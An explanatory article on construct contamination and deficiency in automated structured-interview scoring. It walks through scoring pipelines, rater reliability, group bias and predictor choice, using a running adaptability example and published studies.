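# Construct contamination and construct deficiency in automated assessment: the case of structured interview scoring

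## What contamination and deficiency are, and how a machine scores an interview

Construct contamination and construct deficiency are the two basic faults of an assessment. The construct is the attribute an assessment is meant to measure, such as knowledge of history or adaptability at work, which nobody can observe directly. Contamination is variation in the scores that comes from anything other than the construct. Deficiency is variation in the construct that the scores do not reflect. If a history test uses needlessly difficult English, reading skill contaminates the scores, because pupils who know their history but read poorly lose marks. If the test has no questions on half of the syllabus, it is deficient, even if the questions it does have are good.

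Employers encounter both contamination and deficiency when they interview applicants. An ordinary interview follows the conversation, so one applicant may talk about a failed project and the next about football. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers on the same rating scale. Most structured interviews aim to measure competencies, which are job-related clusters of knowledge, skills and dispositions. The format also suits automation, because a company can record hundreds of people answering the same question and have software score the recordings.

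Suppose an employer wants adaptable staff and asks each applicant to describe a time when they had to adapt to a substantial change. Adaptability has distinct parts, or facets, including noticing that something has changed and adjusting a plan. One applicant says that when her firm replaced its ordering software, she spotted early on that the old stock codes would no longer match and rewrote the delivery schedule before the first lorry went out. Another applicant did much the same thing but takes twice as long to tell it. If the longer answer scores higher because of its extra words, length has contaminated the score. If the scoring considers only the new plan and ignores how applicants noticed the change, the score is deficient.

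Deficiency in this sense is a fault of the measurement, though it is easy to confuse with a weakness of the applicant. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, similarly distinguishes failing to demonstrate a competence from demonstrating poor practice. An applicant may have noticed the change without saying how.

### From the recording to the score

In the most common automated format, the applicant sits alone, reads each question on a screen and records an answer on video. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) describe one such system in detail in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*. They recruited 511 college students to apply for an imaginary job. Each student answered six questions in random order, with a few minutes to prepare and one to three minutes to speak. One question asked about a recent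 uncomfortable or difficult work situation and how the student had approached it, which is similar to the question about adapting to change.

A speech recognition service then transcribed the audio, and other programs turned the transcript, audio and video into about 7,877 numbers for each student. About 7,502 of these were frequencies of words and of two- and three-word phrases, along with counts of words in psychologically meaningful categories. Roughly 125 described the voice, including its loudness and several measures of quality such as jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness. Roughly 250 described movements of the facial muscles and body.

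At least three members of a trained panel watched the videos and rated each student on seven attributes: the Big Five personality traits, perceived intelligence and hireability. The researchers averaged the ratings and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce those averages from the 7,877 numbers. They tested it on students whose data had not been used in training. This was necessary because, with fifteen times as many inputs as people, some inputs will correlate with the ratings by chance.

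Convergence, the correlation between the machine's scores and human ratings of the same attribute, ranged from .03 for agreeableness to .47 for extraversion, and was .43 for hireability. Personality and hireability are not competencies in the strict sense, and each rater judged all six answers together, so the assessment was looser than many structured interviews. The sequence of steps is the same, though: recording, transcript, measurements, a model trained on human ratings, and a score.

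Newer systems can skip the list of measurements. A developer gives a large language model the transcript, the question and the rating scale, and asks for a score. *When AI Should Not Decide* cites research on how model choice and prompt wording influence such scores.

The word "predictor" means different things in different fields. People who build scoring models use it for one measured input, such as a word count, a phrase or a pitch value, while personnel psychologists usually use it for a whole test, or anything else an employer uses to forecast how someone will do the job. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), uses the word in the psychologists' sense when it pairs critical reasoning skills, the predictor, with decision making on the job. In that sense, the finished interview score is itself a predictor,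 and the 7,877 numbers that go into the trained model are the inputs used to compute it.

### From job performance to test scores

Personnel psychologists first studied contamination and deficiency in the measures they used to check their tests. An employer who hires with a reasoning test wants evidence that high scorers go on to do the job well, which requires a measure of job performance, such as a supervisor's rating, a sales figure or a grade from a training course. The field calls this measure the criterion. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, recounts that by the middle of the twentieth century psychologists had run hundreds of studies comparing tests with criteria, but had taken much more care over the tests. Critics said that production records and sales volumes covered only part of a worker's performance, which is deficiency, and also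 varied with working conditions outside the worker's control, which is contamination.

In 1949, Thorndike proposed an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone, which any real measure can only approximate. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) observed that psychologists insisted on checking their tests but had given little systematic thought to constructing the criterion. SIOP adapts their classification as a list of four faults. Deficiency is the omission of pertinent elements from the criterion, and contamination is the inclusion of extraneous ones. The other two, which are discussed less often, are unequal units along the scale and "distortion", which means combining the right elements with the wrong weights.

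A supervisor's rating of an employee's decisions can be contaminated if the supervisor already knows the employee's test score. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) found both contamination and deficiency in the grades that the American armed services had long used to check their entrance tests. The grades came largely from written examinations, so they probably depended more on verbal ability than the job did. They could also leave out the handling of equipment, which might be essential to the job. The council added that hands-on tests of job performance can also be contaminated, because a rater watching someone take apart a rifle may respond to race, gender or appearance.

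All of this concerned the criterion, but Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, turned attention to the test. Many attributes have no criterion that everyone would accept, and for those they proposed asking which constructs account for differences in how people perform. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, trace this idea from that paper to Messick's *Validity* (1989), a handbook chapter that brought the existing kinds of validity together under construct validity. On this account, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so a test may be valid as a measure of mathematical vocabulary but invalid as a measure of mathematical ability.

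Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* gives the definitions now in general use. "Construct underrepresentation" means that the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important facets of the construct. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means that it is too broad, and that scores vary reliably with something other than the construct. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association publishes with two other bodies, treats these terms as synonyms for deficiency and contamination, respectively. Messick held that both occur in every assessment, so the useful question about an interview score is how much of each it has.

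Messick also divided contamination by its direction. Irrelevant difficulty lowers the scores of people who have the attribute, as hard English does on a history test. Irrelevant easiness raises the scores of people who lack the attribute, for instance because they have seen the material before. Peh and colleagues give a recent example from tests that let candidates use an AI assistant. A candidate who pastes in the assistant's answer can score as well as a skilled user, and the score then measures the assistant. An applicant would gain in a similar way by using a second screen to read out a chatbot's story about adapting to change.

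What counts as irrelevant depends on the definition of the construct, so nobody can call a predictor contaminated until the construct has been defined. Messick called the question of what is irrelevant tricky and contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American teachers had defined to include it. The same is true of adaptability. Telling a clear story about a change at work is different from having handled the change well, so for most jobs fluency would be contamination. But if the employer is hiring people to lead others through reorganisations, and has defined adaptability to include explaining a change to a team, then the interview should measure some of that fluency.

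### Sources and manifestations of bias

Booth and colleagues applied these ideas to machine scoring and arranged them in a causal order, in which contamination and deficiency are sources that can produce measurement bias. A diagram in their published article labels this bias a "manifestation". It occurs when people who are equal on the construct receive systematically different scores, or scores of different accuracy, depending on their group.

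Contamination and deficiency need not produce bias. An error that raises or lowers everyone's score regardless of group makes the scores inaccurate but not biased in this sense. For example, if long answers about adapting to change earn undeserved points, but men and women speak for equally long on average, the error disadvantages terse people of both sexes without disadvantaging either sex as a group. If one group tends to give longer answers for reasons unrelated to adaptability, the same contamination biases scores against the other group. Deficiency can also produce bias. If applicants from two professions are equally adaptable overall, but one profession trains people to notice changes early and the other to re-plan quickly, a score that leaves out noticing will understate the first group's adaptability and overstate the second's.

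An unrepresentative training sample can cause both deficiency and contamination. Booth and colleagues give the example of a system that judges hireability from tone of voice and was trained only on White applicants. It will miss the ways other applicants signal competence (deficiency) and apply patterns to them that hold only for White applicants (contamination).

Booth and colleagues look for sources of error by treating each step of the scoring process as a message that passes from a sender, through a noisy channel, to a receiver. Information can be lost or added at each step. A speech impediment may interrupt the applicant's words. A poor internet connection may damage the recording, and connection quality varies with income. Software that reads facial expressions is less accurate for people with darker skin. Raters add their own expectations. Corruption of stored files is less of a concern,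 because it is rare and there is no reason to expect it to affect one group more than another.

Their own results include a gender gap whose source they could not identify. The human raters scored women slightly above men on hireability, by 0.11 of a standard deviation, and the gap widened to 0.37 in the machine's scores. The researchers had kept gender out of the predictors, but pitch and other voice measures often carry information about gender and may also carry information about the attribute. A predictor can therefore be partly relevant and partly contaminated, so deleting it can also remove relevant information.

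Booth and colleagues argue that a model whose rules stay fixed after training cannot be a source of bias, so any bias must come from the data or the developers' decisions. This is partly a matter of definition. Fitting the model determines the weight of each of the 7,877 predictors, and the team noticed that the machine's scores ran only from about 3 to 6, while the human ratings ran from 1 to 7. A narrower spread makes a given gap between groups larger in standard deviations, so some of the widening in group gaps may come from the fitting. Calling the developers the source because they chose the model keeps the argument consistent but does little to help locate the problem.

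The comparison itself has a more serious limit. Since nobody can observe hireability, Booth and colleagues use human ratings in its place and check whether groups with the same ratings get different machine scores. If the raters favour one group and the model reproduces their preference, the ratings and scores agree and the comparison does not detect the bias. For this reason, they call careful training and monitoring of raters essential.

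### Two facets and the length of an answer

A small calculation shows why developers can miss the faults even when they check their scores carefully. Let the construct, adaptability, be the sum of two facets, noticing a change (C1) and adjusting a plan (C2). Let L be the length of the applicant's answer. Suppose that C1, C2 and L are independent and that each has a variance of 1. The construct C1 + C2 then has a variance of 2, because the variances of independent quantities add.

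The correlation between a score and the construct is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. Here the covariance equals the number of facets they share. A score of C1 + L shares one facet with the construct and has a variance of 2, so the correlation is 1/√(2 × 2), or .50. A score of C1 alone also shares one facet but has a variance of 1, which gives 1/√(2 × 1), or .71. A score of C1 + C2 + L shares both facets and has a variance of 3, which gives 2/√(2 × 3), or .82.

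The squared correlation between the score and the construct is the share of the construct's variance that the score explains. *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter in an open textbook, defines the "relevance" of a criterion the same way, as the percentage of variance in Thorndike's ultimate criterion that the actual measure explains.

| Score | Fault | Correlation with the construct | Variance explained |
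|---|---|---|---|
| C1 + L | deficiency and contamination | .50 | 25% |
| C1 | deficiency | .71 | 50% |
| C1 + C2 + L | contamination | .82 | 67% |
| C1 + C2 + 1.41 × L | contamination | .71 | 50% |
| (2 × C1) + C2 | wrong weights only | .95 | 90% |

The second and fourth rows have the same correlation, .71. One score misses half of adaptability and is unaffected by length, so it needs a new predictor. The other covers all of adaptability but gives length somewhat more weight, so it needs a predictor removed. A developer who knows only the correlation cannot tell which repair to make. The last row shows Brogden and Taylor's distortion, which is mild by comparison. Counting one facet double lowers the correlation very little, while dropping a facet, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, lowers it much more.

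Facets are seldom independent in practice. People who notice changes early are probably better than average at adjusting their plans. If C1 and C2 correlate at .50, a score based on C1 alone correlates .87 with the construct. The high correlation makes the omission of C2 harder to detect, but it still matters for applicants who are strong on one facet and weak on the other.

Random error, such as a rater's lapses of attention, would lower the correlation to .82 if its variance were 1, just as L does. *Terms to Remember*, the glossary of the same textbook, counts random error as contamination. Messick's definition covers only reliable variance, so it excludes random error. Messick's usage is better for interviews, because random error and reliable contamination behave differently as the interview gets longer. If the error is independent across questions, averaging six answers cuts its variance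 to a sixth and raises the correlation from .82 to .96. But an applicant who is equally long-winded on all six questions keeps the whole advantage, and the correlation stays at .82.

Length is a plausible contaminant, but it does not affect all scorers. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that a scoring system built on a large language model was robust to answers padded with empty text, such as a restatement of the question. Spelling mistakes noticeably affected its scores only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Earlier studies had found that human raters scored texts with and without spelling errors very differently. Human raters can therefore introduce contamination that a machine would otherwise avoid.

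That possibility matters because developers cannot measure the construct directly, so they cannot compute the correlations in the table above. They can compute convergence with human ratings instead. Suppose the raters do respond to length, so that their ratings equal C1 + C2 + L. A perfect score, C1 + C2, then converges with the ratings at 2/√(2 × 3), or .82. The worst score in the table, C1 + L, shares one facet and answer length with the ratings, and it also converges at .82. However, the perfect score correlates with the construct at 1.00, and the worst score at .50.

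The National Research Council had warned of this. It said that contamination of the criterion is most serious when the irrelevant factors correlate with the predictors, by which it meant whole tests. It also warned that deficiency does the most harm when the criterion lacks elements of the job that the predictors measure. In the adaptability example, that happens if the raters attend only to how applicants noticed the change, so that their ratings equal C1. The score that leaves out planning then converges at 1.00, and the complete score at .71. An employer comparing two vendors on convergence would choose the one whose score covers only half of the competency.

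## Defining the competency and collecting human ratings

A scoring model learns from human ratings, so the people who define the competency, write the questions and rate the answers determine much of what its scores mean. Their work starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in a job do and the knowledge, skills and abilities they need. An employer hiring warehouse supervisors might watch some of them at work, interview their managers and collect examples of changes that supervisors handled well or badly. These examples show whether adaptability matters in the job and what form it takes.

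Interviews can fail at this step even when every question is reasonable. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, surveyed 911 people about software engineering interviews and audited 945 published practice questions. Most of the questions tested knowledge that an ordinary software project could use. Romaniuk argues that the interviews can still be invalid, because employers test more topics than the vacancy requires and judge the answers without a common standard derived from the job. The respondents rated four periods since 2005 from memory, so the survey is better evidence of how engineers see hiring than of how well it works.

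Software can do some of the work of job analysis. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six studies of machine learning in hiring. In one, a model extracted the required knowledge and skills from job descriptions as well as people did. Koenig and colleagues present this as an aid to traditional job analysis, which it may not fully replace. A model that reads only the job description will also miss whatever the description leaves out.

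### From the definition to the rating scale

The employer next writes a definition of the competency and its facets. For the running example, the definition could be "noticing that circumstances at work have changed, and adjusting plans to suit". It also helps to state what the definition excludes, such as skill in telling the story. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, advise choosing attributes that are visible in an interview, because neither a rater nor a machine can score behaviour that never appears.

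Hickman and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict job performance directly, without first defining a competency, inherits any bias in the supervisors' ratings of performance. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon chose instead to model ratings of defined skills because they expected the result to be easier to explain, easier to defend in court and more clearly related to the job.

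The next step is to write the questions, each of which should draw out particular facets. Hickman and colleagues wrote one question for each of the Big Five personality traits. To elicit conscientiousness, for example, they asked students to describe a long-term project they had managed and how they had kept it moving. To elicit emotional stability, they asked about a recent uncomfortable or difficult work situation, a question the students in Booth and colleagues' study also answered. An answer might also reveal adaptability, but the question doesn't ask how the applicant noticed that something had changed. An employer who wants to score noticing could add "How did you first realise that things were changing?" Without such a prompt, the recording already has the deficiency, and no later step can correct it.

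Raters then need a common standard. A behaviourally anchored rating scale describes, for several points on the scale, the kind of behaviour that earns that score. A short one for adaptability might look like this:

| Rating | Noticing a change | Adjusting a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned of the change only after it had caused a problem | Kept to the old plan or waited for instructions |
| 3 | Understood the change once it was announced and saw its main effect on their own work | Changed their own tasks after the change took effect |
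| 5 | Picked up early signs and worked out effects that others had missed | Reworked the plan before the change took effect and revised it when problems appeared |

The applicant who spotted that the old stock codes would no longer match earns a 5 for noticing. She rewrote the delivery schedule before the first lorry went out but doesn't describe revising it later, so a rater might give her a 4 for adjusting. The anchors do not include length or fluency, and scoring the two facets in separate columns keeps a strong answer on one from masking a weak answer on the other. Raters also need a way to record that an applicant gave no evidence on a facet, because a 1 would indicate poor behaviour.

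At Amazon, four psychologists with doctorates drafted the questions from job analysis data and wrote descriptions of good and poor responses, which became the anchors. Six others then checked that the material was related to the job and likely to prompt the intended behaviour. Hickman and colleagues point out that detailed anchors describe behaviour specific to one question, so a model trained on the resulting ratings may transfer less well to new questions.

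### Training raters and checking their agreement

Hickman and colleagues gave their raters one to two hours of "frame-of-reference" training, in which the raters learned the trait definitions, went through the scale, made practice ratings and discussed how to interpret interviewees' behavior. Amazon's 40 raters, all with training in psychology or assessment, attended a three-hour session and then spent four weeks rating practice recordings. Each week they compared their ratings with benchmark scores that three in-house experts had agreed on. During the real scoring, the team mixed in five benchmark cases a week to catch raters whose scoring had drifted.

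The usual check is agreement between raters. An intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between applicants rather than differences between raters and random error. For a single Amazon rater, it was only .21 to .29, depending on the skill. Averaging partly cancels the raters' independent errors, and Liu and colleagues report .91 to .94 for the mean rating.

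The second set of figures looks too high. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of a single rater. For decision making, *r* was .27, which gives .69 for six raters and .94 for 40. Liu and colleagues report .94, but no more than six people rated any participant. Their values for the other skills also match an average over all 40 raters. The ratings used to train the model therefore probably had a reliability of about .6 to .7, which is respectable but leaves a good deal of noise.

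Contamination can raise agreement between raters, so high agreement, the standard check, does not show that the ratings are free of it either. Take the two facets from the previous section, noticing (C1) and adjusting (C2), each with a variance of 1, and suppose that every rater adds random error with a variance of 3. Two raters who attend only to the facets will have an agreement of 2/5, or .40. If both also reward the length of the answer (L, variance 1), they share three sources of variation instead of two, and their agreement rises to 3/6, or .50. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) makes the more general point, using expert ratings of classroom teaching, that human labels researchers treat as "gold" contain error that the commonly reported measures of label quality can miss.

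Agreement that raters reach by discussion is even weaker evidence. In one of the studies in Koenig and colleagues' article, two trained experts rated each answer from 1 to 5. When their ratings were more than a point apart, they met and discussed the answer until they were within a point. Discussion can correct a careless rating, but it can also lead both raters to the same mistake, and the final ratings are no longer independent.

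### What the model copies

Training a model chooses the weights that best reproduce the ratings. Because the procedure has no direct measure of the construct, it cannot separate the part of a rating that came from the anchors from the part that came from an irrelevant impression. If the raters reward length, so that their ratings equal C1 + C2 + L, and the model has a predictor for each of the three, it will give all three the same weight. Its scores then correlate 1.00 with the ratings, while the clean score, C1 + C2, correlates only .82 with them, as calculated earlier.

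A developer who suspects the word count and removes it would see convergence fall from 1.00 to .82 and probably conclude that the change had made the model worse.

This matters in practice because vendors present convergence as the mark of quality. *The science behind AI scored*, a help page from HireVue, which sells automated interviews, states that experts recommend a correlation of .60 between machine and human ratings and that HireVue's own models average .77. The clean and contaminated scores in the example above would both meet the .60 standard, as would C1 + L, the worst score in the earlier table.

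Averaging several raters' scores helps if the contamination is a personal habit. If only one rater in six rewards length, the average rating contains only a sixth of L and correlates .99 with the construct. With three such raters, the correlation is .94. If all six share the habit, it stays at .82. Shared habits are quite possible. Hickman and colleagues suggest that some of the consistency they found across samples could come from stereotypes about appearance that many raters share.

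### Interviewers' ratings and self-reports as training targets

A developer can also train on what applicants say about themselves. Hickman and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on the Big Five traits, using mock video interviews with 1,073 people in three samples:

- 324 online workers who answered loosely structured questions;
- 432 students who answered three questions, two of them about leadership and teamwork;
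- 317 students who answered five questions, one written for each trait.

Three or more trained raters scored each interview, and most participants also completed a personality questionnaire. The researchers measured words, voice and facial movement, then trained a separate regression model for each trait, sample and type of target, 30 models in all.

Models trained on interviewers' ratings reached an average convergence of .41 with those ratings when tested on people left out of the training. Models trained on self-reports reached .10. When the researchers applied each model to the other two samples, which had different interview questions, the averages were .37 and .07. The interviewer-trained models did best on extraversion, at .65 within samples, and worst on emotional stability, at .27, which fits the advice to choose visible attributes. Another 99 students took the same interview twice,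 about two weeks apart on average. Their two machine scores correlated about .50 for interviewer-trained models and .46 for self-report models, well below what personality questionnaires achieve.

The interviewers and the machine worked from the same recording, while the questionnaire covered the person's life in general, so the difference between .41 and .10 does not prove that interviewers judge personality more accurately than people judge themselves. Self-reports and interviewers' ratings of the same trait were also only weakly correlated, at .33 for extraversion and .09 for conscientiousness.

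The study's results suggest that interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness also measured something else. Earlier research links conscientiousness to school grades. In the two student samples, self-reported conscientiousness correlated .22 and .25 with high school grades and close to zero with verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. Interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness showed the opposite pattern, correlating .09 and .10 with grades but .17 and .19 with the verbal scores. Perhaps the interviewers were partly rating how well the students spoke. Models trained on these ratings also produced scores that correlated .10 to .19 with the verbal test in samples not used to train them. In all three samples, those models gave higher scores for a higher word count and for words longer than six letters.

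These correlations are small, the students reported their own grades and test scores, and college grades showed no such split, so this is only a hint of contamination. Word count was also a positive predictor of extraversion in every sample, and there it makes more sense, since talkativeness is part of being extraverted. Hickman and colleagues judged the shared predictors relevant on the whole, but by intuition and after the fact. They recommend that future studies specify the relevant behaviours in advance. (*Personality* traits are not competencies; *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* deals with HireVue's models for the latter.)

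### How many ratings, and how reliable

Raters cost money, so developers want to know how many rated interviews they need. *The Effects of the Training Sample Size, Ground Truth Reliability* (2024) reports an experiment on several sets of automatically scored interviews. The researchers varied the number of training cases and the method of turning language into numbers, and trained models on interviewers' ratings, self-reports and test results. *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought* (Hickman, Liff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the experiment as showing that, for most targets, neither convergence nor the stability of the scores improved much beyond 500 training cases. Two of the four researchers work for HireVue.

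A few hundred cases are enough for research when the target is interviewers' ratings, but the researchers recommend more for a system in use, which has to work across populations and over time. Predicting self-reports or test results also requires larger samples. Embeddings, in which a language model represents each answer as a list of numbers, did better than word counts, particularly when the target was interviewers' ratings.

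The results on the effect of rating reliability were mixed. The researchers could only compare datasets with different levels of reliability, and these datasets also differed in other ways, so the experiment could not isolate the effect. *Using natural language processing and machine learning to replace human content coders* describes a simulation that could isolate it, in which the reliability of the human coders strongly affected how well the model performed.

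More cases and more reliable raters reduce random error, but they don't remove the raters' shared habit of rewarding length. In the two-facet example, a larger sample would only let the model estimate the undeserved weight on L more precisely.

### Amazon's audio simulation

Liu and colleagues built their model on a work simulation that shares most of its steps with a recorded interview. Amazon invited 9,940 interns and recently hired graduates in professional jobs in the United States, and 3,174 took part. Each listened to or read five connected scenarios from a working day and recorded a spoken reply to each. Raters heard all five replies and then scored the person on seven skills, including decision making, active listening and "interpersonal adaptability". The researchers kept only the 1,709 people whom at least five raters had scored, trained the models on 1,196 of them and used the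 rest to choose and test the models.

Software transcribed the replies, and BERT, a language model released in 2018, learned to predict the average human ratings from the transcripts. On the final test set, its scores correlated with those ratings at .66 to .74, with .68 for interpersonal adaptability. If the average ratings had a reliability of about .7, no model could be expected to exceed the square root of that, roughly .84, so the models came fairly close to the limit. They were worse at telling the skills apart. The human ratings of the different skills already correlated strongly with one another, and the machine scores correlated even more strongly. Only oral communication was distinct.

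The team withheld the audio from the models so that they could not learn directly from accent or pitch. But the raters had heard it, and models trained on their ratings learn their impressions wherever the transcript contains traces of what they reacted to. White participants scored higher than Asian participants by 0.43 of a standard deviation in the human ratings and by 0.50 in the machine scores. The gaps were 0.56 and 0.68 for Asian participants who had spent most of their lives outside English-speaking countries, and 0.20 on both measures for those from English-speaking countries. Some of the difference may reflect real differences in communicating in English, which matters in these jobs. Transcription errors may add to it, as the software got about 21% of words wrong for Chinese-accented speakers and 11% for American-accented ones.

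Managers' ratings of job performance provided an outside check. Among 290 people whose data were not used to train the models, the average machine score correlated .12 with overall performance, and the average human rating .13. The models reproduced the raters' scores well, but those scores were weakly related to the managers' ratings. The word count of the replies was unrelated to performance (−.01), so for these jobs any credit a rater gave for length would have been contamination.

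### How well structured interviews predict performance

A correlation of .12 understates the value of the simulation because everyone in the sample had already passed Amazon's tests and structured interviews. Most people with poor skills never joined the company, and a narrower range of skill lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction. Correcting for this and for the unreliability of managers' ratings raises the correlation to .23. The main dispute about how well interviews work is over how large such corrections should be.

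McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, produced the best-known estimate of how well structured interviews predict job performance. The average raw correlation across 36 results was .28, which rose to .37 after they corrected for unreliable performance ratings and to .51 after they also corrected for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, rejected the range restriction correction. McDaniel and colleagues had based it on the 14 of 245 studies that reported how much the range had narrowed, then applied it to all 245. Many of the other studies probably tested current employees hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring by another method narrows the range of interview scores only slightly, unless that method correlates very highly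 with the interview.

They therefore kept the .37 and combined it with a recalculated .45 from a newer meta-analysis. The result was .42 for structured interviews, compared with .19 for unstructured interviews and .31 for cognitive ability tests. Earlier reviews had estimated .51 for both structured interviews and cognitive ability tests.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that restriction may have occurred even where good data on it are lacking. They cite older meta-analyses in which studies of applicants and of current employees gave roughly equal correlations, and would estimate the missing range from national test norms, adjusted downwards. If they are right, .42 is too low. They also expect restriction to be larger when researchers compare a new method, such as a recorded video interview, with an established one that measures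 much the same thing. Amazon's study fits this case because its participants had already passed structured interviews, which gives some support to the corrected figure of .23.

Both sides are arguing about an average over very different interviews. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* notes that structured interviews have the highest average validity but also a wide spread, because employers use them to measure many different constructs. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) points out that an interview is a method. The .42 average is therefore not specific to any one competency, and an employer cannot assume that an interview about adaptability will reach it.

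It has also been hard to establish what interviews measure, partly because of contamination. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) found that interview ratings overlap less with cognitive ability than earlier meta-analyses had concluded. One reason was that it excluded samples in which interviewers might have seen applicants' test scores. Knowing a test score can contaminate an interviewer's rating just as it can a supervisor's, and a model trained on that rating would learn to favor whatever features of the answers go with high test scores.

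## Choosing predictors from theory

A model can copy a rater's habit only if its inputs reflect what the rater reacted to, so developers have some control over contamination when they choose the predictors. Correlations with the ratings are a poor guide, because word count may correlate better than anything an applicant says about adapting to change. Theory can justify a predictor by explaining why people who differ on the construct should also differ on the predictor. Adaptable people notice changes early, so they can usually describe an early sign of a change when asked. This is a reason to include a predictor that records whether an answer describes one. It is much harder to explain why adaptable people would speak at a different pitch.

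### Four steps to an accurate judgment

The psychologist David Funder's 1995 realistic accuracy model describes four steps needed for one person to judge another accurately. The person being judged must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, and the judge must detect it and then use it correctly. According to *Wrapping It Up*, a W. W. Norton textbook summary, the model implies that accurate judgment is difficult. If each step succeeded independently in 80% of cases, all four would succeed in 41%.

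Funder wrote about people judging personality, but Hickman and colleagues apply his model to automated interviews by treating the machine as a special kind of rater. The model also fits competencies such as adaptability. For example, an applicant may have noticed that her firm's old stock codes would not match its new ordering software. That behaviour is relevant, but it happened months before the interview, so it becomes available only if she mentions it. Detection then requires the speech recognition to transcribe "stock codes" correctly and some predictor to respond to what she said. A word count increases when she adds the sentence but does not reflect its meaning. Finally, the scoring model has to give the predictor a sensible weight.

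A failure at any of the first three steps leaves the score deficient, while giving weight to irrelevant behaviour at the fourth contaminates it.

Interview questions affect the first two steps. Studies had consistently found that strangers judge neuroticism badly, and *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* proposed that the strangers had seen people in situations that gave neuroticism little chance to show. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence from interviews. Its 646 participants, who were applying for a fictitious management traineeship, answered two general questions, such as how their best friend would describe them, and four questions that each targeted one trait. Trained raters agreed more closely when they used the targeted questions. The reliability of their ratings rose from .53 to .65 for honesty and humility, and from .71 to .75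 for conscientiousness.

Detection can fail even when the answer contains the evidence. In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists time-stamped observations about the words, voice and video before it scores an answer. Two people checked 870 of these observations against the recordings and found full support for 90% of those about words, 75% of those about voice and 77% of those about video. The team also examined the 30 answers on which the system did worst compared with a simpler model, and traced 25 of these failures to wrong or missing observations.

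### Cues and the two links of the lens model

In Egon Brunswik's lens model, a judge sees an attribute through a set of cues, much as an eye sees an object through a lens. Each cue is linked to both the attribute and the judgment. The strength of the first link, which Brunswik called the cue's ecological validity, is how informative the cue is about the attribute. The strength of the second is how much the judge relies on the cue.

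Human ratings tell a developer about the link from cue to judgment only. Nobody can measure the link from adaptability to a cue directly, so the developer has to argue for it from theory. Suppose that three cues are independent of one another and have these correlations:

| Cue | With adaptability | With the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an early sign of the change | .50 | .40 |
| Describes a revised plan | .50 | .20 |
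| Word count | .00 | .50 |

A model that learns from the ratings will weight the cues by the values in the right-hand column. The correlation between its score and adaptability is the sum of each weight times the cue's correlation with adaptability, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is .30/.67, or .45, while convergence with the ratings is .67. If the developer drops word count because no theory supports it, the score correlates .67 with adaptability and .45 with the ratings. A developer who chose the score with higher convergence would again choose the worse one.

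The weights matter as well, because these raters give planning too little weight and a model fitted to their ratings will do the same. If the developer weights the first two cues equally, the correlation with adaptability rises to .71 and convergence falls to .42.

### Candidate predictors for adaptability

Before fitting a model, a developer can write down what each candidate could reflect and what else it might carry. For adaptability, such a list might look like this:

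| Candidate predictor | Facet it could reflect | Irrelevant variation it may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a sign of the change before it took effect | Noticing | Coaching; how much warning the employer gave |
| Names effects of the change on other tasks or people | Noticing | Breadth of the applicant's job; length of the answer |
| Compares the old plan with the new one | Adjusting | Authority to change plans; skill in storytelling |
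| Words of cause and condition, such as "because" and "if" | Adjusting | Education; formal speaking style |
| Embedding of the whole answer | Possibly both | Occupation; dialect; length |
| Word count | Neither directly | Talkativeness; fluency in the language |
| Speech rate and pauses | Neither | Nerves; accent; speech impediments |
| Smiles and head movements | Neither | Culture; lighting; camera position |

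Only the first four predictors have a clear reason to be there, and none of them measures adaptability alone. A junior clerk, for example, may notice every change but have no authority to rewrite a schedule. Some predictors are also easy to fake, since an applicant can learn to say "I noticed early on" without having noticed anything. *Better job application systems* (2025) recommends choosing behavioural cues that are hard to fake, and describes a prototype that does this for general mental ability. For adaptability, that would favour details of what the applicant noticed over stock phrases about noticing. Expert judges can then check whether the facets in the middle column are plausible.

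### What each family of predictors adds and misses

Word count is the simplest predictor and often a strong one. A longer answer about adapting to change has more room for evidence, but a model that measures the evidence directly does not need length as a predictor. But leaving word count out may not remove its influence. Stevenor and colleagues (2024) scored the Big Five personality traits from embeddings and from indicators of which individual words each answer contained. The scores still correlated strongly with word count for every trait except emotional stability. Longer answers usually contain more distinct words, so the indicators probably reflected length.

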